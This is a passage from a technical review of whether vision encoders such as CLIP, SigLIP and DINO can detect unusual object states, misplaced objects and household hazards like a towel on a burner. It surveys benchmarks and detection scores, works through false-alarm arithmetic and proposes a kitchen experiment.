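To find where the models go wrong, Newman and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings with t-SNE, a method designed to place points in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. The captions clustered by object, and captions for different states of the same object had very similar embeddings.

Caption embeddings can cluster by object and still encode the object's state. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) approximates CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "sliced apple" by adding a vector for the attribute to a vector for the object. If the object vectors are longer than the attribute vectors, the captions cluster by object even though every "sliced" caption includes the same attribute vector.

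A detector that uses state captions also needs this shift to point the same way as the shift between images of the two states. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AA-CLIP*, show photographs of visibly damaged products that match a description of a normal product better than a description of the damage. They added small trainable layers to the text encoder and penalised any overlap between the average "normal" embedding $T_N$ and the average "anomalous" embedding $T_A$:

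$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = |\langle T_N, T_A\rangle|^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two are at right angles. The separation also held for kinds of object absent from this training, so at least part of the fault is on the text side and can be repaired.

A name-based detector that lists only objects will probably not flag a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. CLIP recognised 92% of the objects in ChangeIt-Frames across all their states, so burnt or sliced bread will usually still match "bread".

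For a memory-based detector, the maps of image embeddings matter more. In Newman and colleagues' example, embeddings of bacon in two states overlap, and cropping the image moves them more than the change of state does. Similarly, a robot moving closer to the stove might shift the embedding more than the frying does. One reason, according to *Disentangling Visual Embeddings for Attributes and Objects* (2022), is that encoders trained to classify objects, often on images with randomly altered colours, tend to become insensitive to attributes.

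An embedding can encode an object's state even if a two-dimensional map doesn't show it. Suppose an embedding has 768 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.03 across photographs, and frying shifts just one of them by 0.12. The squared distance between the embeddings of two photographs of bacon in the same state would average 2 × 768 × 0.03², or 1.38. A difference in state would add only 0.12², or 0.014, so the two groups would overlap on the map. Yet a classifier that used the shifted number, with a threshold halfway between the two states, would be wrong only 2.3% of the time.

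The overlap is a bigger problem for a nearest-neighbour detector, which relies on distances. However, the frames come from many videos, so backgrounds and camera angles vary far more than they would in one family's kitchen. In a familiar room, an object's state might account for a larger share of the distance.

### Recovering the state with a classifier

An experiment with household states shows that CLIP's image embedding often does contain them. Kawaharazuka, Obinata and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task ...*, wanted robots to recognise whether doors are open, lights are on and taps are running. They wrote several captions for each state, such as "open door" and "closed door", and combined the image's cosines with them into a weighted sum. Because all embeddings have length 1, this sum is the same as a single product with the image embedding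 $e$:

$$\sum_i w_i \cos(e,t_i) = e \cdot \Big(\sum_i w_i t_i\Big)$$

The method is therefore a linear probe whose direction must be a weighted sum of caption embeddings. In the simplest version, captions for one state have a weight of 1 and captions for the other have a weight of −1. In the tuned version, a search algorithm chooses the weights using 20 labelled photographs, ten of each state. The table gives the accuracy on 20 other photographs per state pair. Guessing would score 50%.

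| State to recognise | Equal weights | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator open or closed | 85% | 95% |
| Cabinet open or closed | 80% | 90% |
| Microwave open or closed | 50% | 90% |
| Glass door open or closed | 50% | 90% |
| Light on or off | 80% | 95% |
| Display on or off | 95% | 95% |
| Tap running or not | 70% | 70% |
| Kitchen clean or not | 85% | 100% |

Equally weighted captions were useless for identifying the microwave's state, but weighting the same captions differently recovered it from the same image embeddings. For the tap, the tuned weights were right on all 20 photographs used for tuning but on only 14 of the new ones, which shows the risk of tuning on a small sample. The table shows results for the most successful of three tuning objectives. With the other two, accuracy on the microwave was 75%.

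A family could make a useful check for an open refrigerator door from ten photographs of the refrigerator open and ten of it closed, but the check would not detect states the family hadn't photographed.

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests finer differences, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. Its 404 pairs of frames come from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. A model has to match each image to its description and each description to its image, and identify the change. Guessing gets everything right for 1.6% of pairs. Qwen2.5-VL, the best open-weight model tested, got everything right for 5.5%, and GPT-4o for 10.9%. Newer models have replaced both, but the analysis of Qwen2.5-VL's errors is still useful because it separates the image encoder from the language model that gives the answer.

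In the two matching tasks, the tested models often gave the same answer for both images or both descriptions, which accounted for 93% of incorrect predictions. For Qwen2.5-VL, Ukai and colleagues then assigned the first description to the image for which the model gave it the higher probability. This raised the share of pairs with both images correctly described from 18% to 74%. Part of the gain comes from requiring the two images to have different descriptions, which raises the chance of guessing a pair correctly from 25% to 50%. But 74% is well above 50%, so the image encoder preserved much of the state information.

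The distance between the two images' embeddings was a poor guide to whether Qwen2.5-VL recognised the states. Their average cosine similarity was 0.433 in the pairs the model described correctly and 0.447 in the others. These low values do not show that a change of state moves an embedding far, because the camera wearer also moves between frames and Ukai and colleagues give no similarity for pairs in which the state stayed the same.

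The size and kind of the change mattered more. GPT-4o got everything right for 15.8% of pairs with a significant visual difference and 3.2% of those with a slight one. Its rate was 17.4% for positional states, such as open or closed, and 5.6% for functional states, such as on or off. A burner left on could be among the hardest cases, especially if it has no visible flame.

#### Do newer encoders do better?

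The benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs described earlier includes 15 pairs that differ in state or condition, such as whether the ground is wet. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports that larger models and more training data helped only with differences in state and colour. With images 224 pixels wide, OpenAI's large CLIP model matched both captions correctly in 20% of the state pairs, SigLIP in 53% and the best model in 73%.

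*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds results for SigLIP 2, which at that resolution was right on nine of the 15 state pairs (60%) but on only 7% of the pairs that differ in position. At a higher resolution, the figures were 47% and 20%. State therefore seems easier than arrangement for this encoder, though the sample is small. The gain over the original CLIP is also exaggerated, because the benchmark was built by searching for photographs that CLIP confused.

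Fine-tuning can improve the original CLIP too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on long descriptions and on pairs of photographs from before and after an edit, using each photograph's caption as a wrong answer for the other. Its score on the state pairs rose from 20% to 53%.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) trains linear classifiers on features from the video encoder V-JEPA 2 to tell whether an object changes state during an eight-second clip. It uses 5,000 clips from Ego4D, half of them with a change, and keeps the training and test videos separate. This task differs from noticing a burner that was already on when the robot entered the kitchen, because the clip can show the change as it happens.

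### Detectors that use words such as "damaged"

The strongest evidence that CLIP can flag an unfamiliar state comes from product inspection. *WinCLIP* (Jeong, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compared photographs from MVTec AD, a benchmark of mostly local damage, with captions for normal and anomalous objects. Scoring photographs only by their match with the normal caption, such as "normal bottle", gave an AUROC of 0.342, so damaged objects tended to match that caption better than undamaged ones did.

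Adding "anomalous bottle" as an alternative raised AUROC to 0.740. Replacing the two words with sets of phrases, such as "flawless" and "perfect" for normal objects and "damaged" and "with defect" for anomalous ones, raised it to 0.898. Using more caption templates and several crops of each image raised it to 0.918. Most of the gain came from describing the objects' states, which a list of plain object names leaves out.

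Some of the products are household objects, such as bottles (AUROC 0.99), carpet (1.00), zips (0.92) and toothbrushes (0.88). Adding more specific words, such as "burnt", raised AUROC only from 0.697 to 0.704 on a fried snack from another benchmark.

Jeong and colleagues also tested a memory-based score that uses no captions and instead compares parts of the image with parts of stored normal images. Its AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.879 with one stored image and 0.945 with eight. Damage to a familiar object can therefore raise a distance score, as the geometric model predicts for patches. But inspection photographs show the product close up, while a cracked mug may fill only a few pixels in the view of a robot crossing the kitchen. The caption-based score failed on some very small defects.

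*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection with Pre-trained Segmentation Models* (2023) uses a longer list of state words, including "cracked", "shattered", "bent", "burst", "worn" and "in pieces", while *Res$^2$CLIP* (2026) uses only "damaged" for the anomalous state. In a home, such words could plausibly cover a cracked mug, a shattered glass, a burst bag of flour or a worn power cable, because these objects are damaged regardless of the time of day.

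They do not cover a lit burner, an open refrigerator or a running tap. Nothing is damaged, and each state is normal for part of the day. A caption such as "a burner that is on" could identify the state, but the alarm would also need a rule about when that state matters, for example when there is no pan on the burner.

Even words for damage depend on context. Jeong and colleagues point out that a hole in a piece of cloth may be a defect or a fashion. Similarly, a loaf sliced for breakfast is "in pieces", so a detector with that phrase on its list might flag it as damaged every time.

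## What do tests on household scenes show, and what remains untested?

No published study appears to have tested a CLIP or DINO distance detector on household scenes that combine familiar objects in new ways. Several existing image sets would allow such a test, but researchers have mostly used them to study other questions, such as whether a model can still name an object in an odd place.

### The nearest test of CLIP

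The closest test is in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026). It uses 1,026 photographs collected from the web that show ordinary subjects either where they belong or where they don't, such as a runner on a track or on a highway. CLIP without adaptation had an AUROC of 0.41 on these photographs. The best existing CLIP-based anomaly detector reached 0.62 after training on synthetic images that included labelled anomalies. The paper's own system, CC-CLIP, reached 0.80 with the same training. CC-CLIP adds small trainable layers to CLIP to produce separate embeddings for the subject, its surroundings and the whole scene.

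With this many photographs, 0.41 is about five standard errors below chance, so CLIP did register a difference, but it tended to rate the misplaced subjects as more normal. The score presumably came from comparing each photograph with phrases such as "in a normal place" and "in an unusual place", as CC-CLIP does. If so, the score reflects how CLIP handles those phrases more than distances between images.

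Mishra and colleagues also offer a proof that such detectors must fail, but it shows only that no detector can separate two images with identical embeddings. They argue that CLIP's embeddings barely change when a subject's surroundings change. That is hard to reconcile with the driving experiment, in which unfamiliar streets caused CLIP to raise false alarms on more than half of normal images. Their method assumes one dominant subject, and they leave relations between several objects, such as a towel and a burner, to future work.

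Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) tested three CLIP-type models, including SigLIP, in *Through the Looking Glass*. They used two sets of generated images that pair ordinary scenes with odd ones, such as a child vacuuming a floor and a man vacuuming a beach. Without any training for the task, the models sorted the images into normal and strange correctly 49–61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, SigLIP was right 73% of the time on one set, where people scored 92%, and 82% on the other, where people also scored 82%.

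The fine-tuned result suggests that an encoder can learn to tell odd scenes from ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that the original embeddings separated them. SigLIP may also have relied partly on style. When a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) described the larger set, words such as "digital" and "artistic" appeared in its descriptions of 270 of the strange images and 201 of the normal ones.

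### Naming a misplaced object

The image set that most closely resembles a home is from *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They used VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished flats, to produce 15,773 images of objects from 36 classes.

| Condition | Images |
|---|---|
| Object in its usual place | 2,309 |
| Surroundings replaced with plain grey or noise | 2,309 |
| Object floating 25 cm above its support | 2,934 |
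| Object in an unlikely place, such as a microwave in a bathroom | 1,453 |
| Object both floating and in an unlikely place | 910 |
| Object two to four times its normal size | 5,858 |

Only the 1,453 images of unlikely places show combinations that could easily occur in a home. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object. Both people and the researchers' own recognition network named objects, especially small ones, less accurately when the context was wrong. In a second set, made by pasting objects into photographs, people correctly named 56% of the smallest objects in their original surroundings but only 6% in unsuitable ones.

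These experiments measure recognition, which can be perfect even when a detector raises no alarm, as with the hair dryer in the geometric model. A drop in recognition counts as a failure in these tests, but a detector might be able to use it as a warning.

Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, used an image generator to replace one object in photographs of everyday scenes with something that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. In one office, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop. The set has 18,395 images, including versions with the object removed.

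Six vision-language models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, about 50% of the replacements that fitted the scene well and about 40% of the other replacements. Most of the drop therefore occurred even with objects that suited the scene. In the one model that Merlo and colleagues examined more closely, the middle layers gave more weight to the object's part of the image when the object fitted badly, even if the model then named it wrongly. A network can thus respond to a misfit internally without showing it in its answer. The study used CLIP only to score the names and did not test it as a detector.

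Merlo and colleagues also used VISIONS, a set of 1,136 real photographs of indoor scenes, including kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms. Each scene appears with a suitable or an unsuitable object, on the left or on the right. The set would suit a first test of a distance detector, because moving a suitable object to the other side is a harmless change to compare against. Each scene has only a few photographs, so the set could not represent months of ordinary life in one kitchen.

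CLIP's score for how well a photograph matches an object's name may make it harder to detect that the object is missing. *ORIC* (2025) used this score to find objects that were absent from a photograph but would have suited the scene. A kitchen without its smoke alarm might still match "smoke alarm" fairly well.

### Alarms for misplaced objects

*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) did test alarms. Its COCO-OOC set has 106,036 images made by pasting objects into photographs. In 72,137 of them, the object is in the wrong setting, such as an elephant indoors or a microwave outdoors. In the rest, the object is too large. All the object classes were familiar from training.

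Their detector predicts each object's name twice, once from the object alone and once with help from the other objects in the image. The anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of probabilities, $p$ and $q$, disagree:

$$D = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose the object on its own looks 90% like a hair dryer and 10% like a kettle. If the kitchen around it changes these figures to 20% and 80%, the score is 1.15. A bathroom might change them to 80% and 20%, in which case the score is 0.04.

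This detector had an AUROC of 0.980 on COCO-OOC when it received the correct outlines and names of all objects, and 0.771 when it had to find them itself. But the images may be an easier test than they seem. A simpler score, which treated low confidence in an object's name as a sign of an anomaly, had an AUROC of 0.043. The classifier was nearly always more confident about the pasted objects than about the others, so reversing this score would give 0.957 without comparing an object with its surroundings. Perhaps pasted objects are easy to recognise because nothing covers them.

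On the VirtualHome images, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.709 when given the objects' correct outlines and names, and 0.587 when it had to predict the names. The confidence score reached 0.402, or 0.598 if reversed. In these simulated homes, checking the context therefore helped only when the objects' names were already known.

Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 photographs. Three large vision-language models classified whether the new object fit the scene in its location, its size and the objects around it. All three gave the same label to 73,929 images, and labelled 64,879 of those out of context. Yang and colleagues then trained a smaller model for each criterion and tested these models on 2,000 unedited photographs, in which every object belonged. The models wrongly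 flagged 9% for location, 13% for surrounding objects and 17% for size.

Guessing which object was missing from a scene by counting which objects usually appear together was right 1.5% of the time, barely better than the 1.25% expected from picking one of the 80 categories at random. A log of object pairs from a single home might be more informative, since each family has its own habits.

#### Household hazards

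In *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, Mullen, Goyal and colleagues (2024) describe SafetyDetect, a set of 1,000 VirtualHome scenes. Each scene contains up to five hazards, drawn from 13 kinds such as a stove left on, medicine on the floor or an open refrigerator. GPT-4 found 12% of the hazards when it received a list of the objects without their locations, along with instructions to classify them and some examples. It found 94% when it also received a description of where each object was, such as "medication INSIDE livingroom ON floor", and 96% when it was also asked to explain its reasoning.

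This supports the earlier point that a language model can use the relation between objects only if the text states it. The descriptions came straight from the simulator, so the experiment shows little about whether an image encoder can supply them. The detection rate was 83% with descriptions built from a real robot's camera images. Mullen and colleagues could not give a reliable false alarm rate, because the simulated homes already contained unplanned odd arrangements.

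SafetyDetect has no embedding baseline, and a memory-based detector could not run on it as intended. The robot starts in an unknown home and has no earlier images of it, so there is no nominal set. Newer tests also concentrate on recognising danger or acting safely:

- *HomeSafeBench* (2025) has a robot search simulated homes for hazards, including flammable materials near a source of heat.
- *HomeGuard* (2026) asks a vision-language model whether carrying out an instruction would be dangerous in the scene shown.
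- *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests robot control in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one example, GPT-6 Astra recognised a risk but did not act safely when it controlled the robot.

#### Objects out of place

TIDEE, a simulated robot that tidies rooms, comes closer to a detector of misplaced objects. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) created 8,000 untidy rooms for training by moving objects at random, then trained classifiers to recognise the moved ones. One classifier uses visual features from an object detector, and another uses a text embedding of the object's relations, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa". The visual classifier's average precision for finding misplaced objects was 0.37 out of 1, the text classifier's was 0.17, and the two combined reached 0.39. With perfect information about names and positions, the text classifier reached 0.85, so most of its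 errors came from perception rather than from judging whether an arrangement made sense.

Both classifiers learned from labelled examples of misplaced objects, so neither shows how an embedding distance would perform. Sarch and colleagues also built a version with a memory of one particular room. It compares each object's relations before and after a change, and treats the object as moved if the ratio of unchanged to changed relations is below 0.35. A bowl that loses all its old neighbours has a ratio of 0. A towel that slips from its rail onto the burner might have a new support but still be next to the stove and the worktop. Its ratio would then be 2, so the robot would ignore it. This version also ignores whether doors and drawers are open.

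Some indoor robots learn only from normal images, but their tests define anomalies in other ways. In *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), the normal images show an empty table, so even an ordinary mug counts as an anomaly. *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2022) includes a real robot's recordings of eight kinds of anomaly in university corridors, on which it reports an AUROC of 0.72. Corridors, however, lack most of the loose objects that make a kitchen hard to monitor.

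### Why flagging every new combination is not enough

A detector that flagged every new combination of objects would still be a nuisance, because most new combinations are harmless, such as a library book by the toaster or a birthday cake next to the laptop. A home with 100 types of object has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples.

How quickly the supply runs out depends on how often each pair occurs. If pair $i$ appears on any given day with probability $p_i$, the expected number of pairs appearing for the first time after $n$ days of recording is

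$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

per day. As an invented example, suppose 450 pairs appear every second day on average, 1,500 appear once a month, and the remaining 3,000 appear once in 1,000 days. Suppose also that the robot takes 200 images a day and that each pair, on a day when it occurs, is visible in two of them.

| Days already recorded | New pairs per day | Images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 34 | 29% |
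| 90 | 5 | 5% |
| 365 | 2 | 2% |

In the second year, the home would still produce about 640 new pairs. If the towel landed on the burner once in that year, the useful alarm would be one among hundreds. Triples would make this worse. If a tenth of them each occurred once in 1,000 days, they would add 11 new combinations a day even after a year of recording.

A threshold set on the first fortnight fails in one of two ways. If the designer leaves out one image at a time, the threshold comes out too low, as it does with video frames. On day 15, roughly 58 of the 200 images contain a new pair and trigger an alarm. If the designer leaves out whole days, about 30% of the left-out images contain a pair that the other 13 days lack. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold must then be above the score of an ordinary new pair, so the detector will also miss the towel on the burner if that raises the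 score by the same amount.

A longer recording helps, but a stricter limit on false alarms cancels much of the benefit. After a year, 2% of images still contain a new pair, so a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000 images must let most new pairs pass. These figures assume that the household's habits stay the same. A two-week recording made in July would miss Christmas decorations, and a new baby would make much of the old recording obsolete.

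The detector therefore needs a second stage, such as the language model Sinha and colleagues used, to judge whether a new combination matters. If that stage wrongly called 5% of the 640 new pairs dangerous, the family would get about 32 false alarms in the second year, which might be tolerable. But the second stage can judge only the combinations the first stage flags.

### A test that would settle the question

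A decisive experiment could use one kitchen and one fixed camera. The nominal set would cover at least three months, with every object photographed in many ordinary places. Researchers would then stage six kinds of change, with the gas off:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Unseen object | A toy parrot on the worktop |
| New texture | A striped towel on the usual rail |
| Familiar object from another room | The bathroom hair dryer beside the sink |
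| Same objects in a new relation | The towel on the burner and the pan on the worktop |
| New state | The oven door open for the first time |
| Harmless rearrangement | The towel on a part of the worktop where towels have lain before |

Each change should alter the same share of the image, perhaps 3%, because size alone can affect the score. Moving an object alters both the area it leaves and the area it enters, so the two areas together should equal that share. With 200 separately staged scenes for each change, a detection rate of 15% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

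The encoders should include CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3, plus one with random weights as a control. Each would supply embeddings for the whole-image nearest-neighbour score, the Mahalanobis distance and a patch score. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives a suitable nearest-neighbour patch score for DINOv2. A score that compares object positions, like the scores used in factory inspection, would show what an explicit check of relations adds.

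The most important control would use two versions of the nominal set that differ only in what is on the burner. Version A has pans there but no towels, and version B has towels but no pans. The researchers would score the same two photographs against each version. One photograph shows the towel on the burner and the pan on the worktop, and the other shows them swapped. A detector that responds to the new combination should give the towel on the burner the higher anomaly score with version A, and the pan on the burner the higher score with version B. If the crumpled towel on the burner scores higher both times, the detector is probably responding to the towel's appearance.

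The main result would be the true positive rate for each change when the false alarm rate is 5% on ordinary days outside the nominal set. The rates below are invented to show how to read different outcomes.

| Parrot | Towel on burner | Towel on worktop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 5% | The detector responds to unseen objects but not to the new relation |
| 90% | 60% | 58% | It responds to movement, whether or not the relation is new |
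| 90% | 60% | 8% | It registers the new relation, if the two nominal sets also reverse the ranking |

The hair dryer test needs a similar comparison. If the detector flags the hair dryer no more often than a familiar kitchen object of the same size added to the same spot, it has detected that something was added, not that the object belongs in another room. A high detection rate for the oven door would show that the detector registers some new states, but not that it would register a small red light on a hob.

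The researchers should then repeat the staged changes in a second kitchen while keeping the nominal set from the first. They should report the false alarm rate at the old threshold, and the detection rates after resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms in the new kitchen. If the detector flags the towel on the burner in the first kitchen but not in the second, it can register new combinations only against a background included in its nominal set. A final run with a nominal set from the second kitchen would show how far recording there restores the detection rate.

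If the distance scores miss the towel, the researchers could train a linear classifier on half of the staged scenes and test it on the other half, using different towels and pans. Success would mean that the embedding contains the relation but the score gives it too little weight, so a better score might be enough. If the classifier also failed, a different encoder or an explicit description of which object is where would be more promising.
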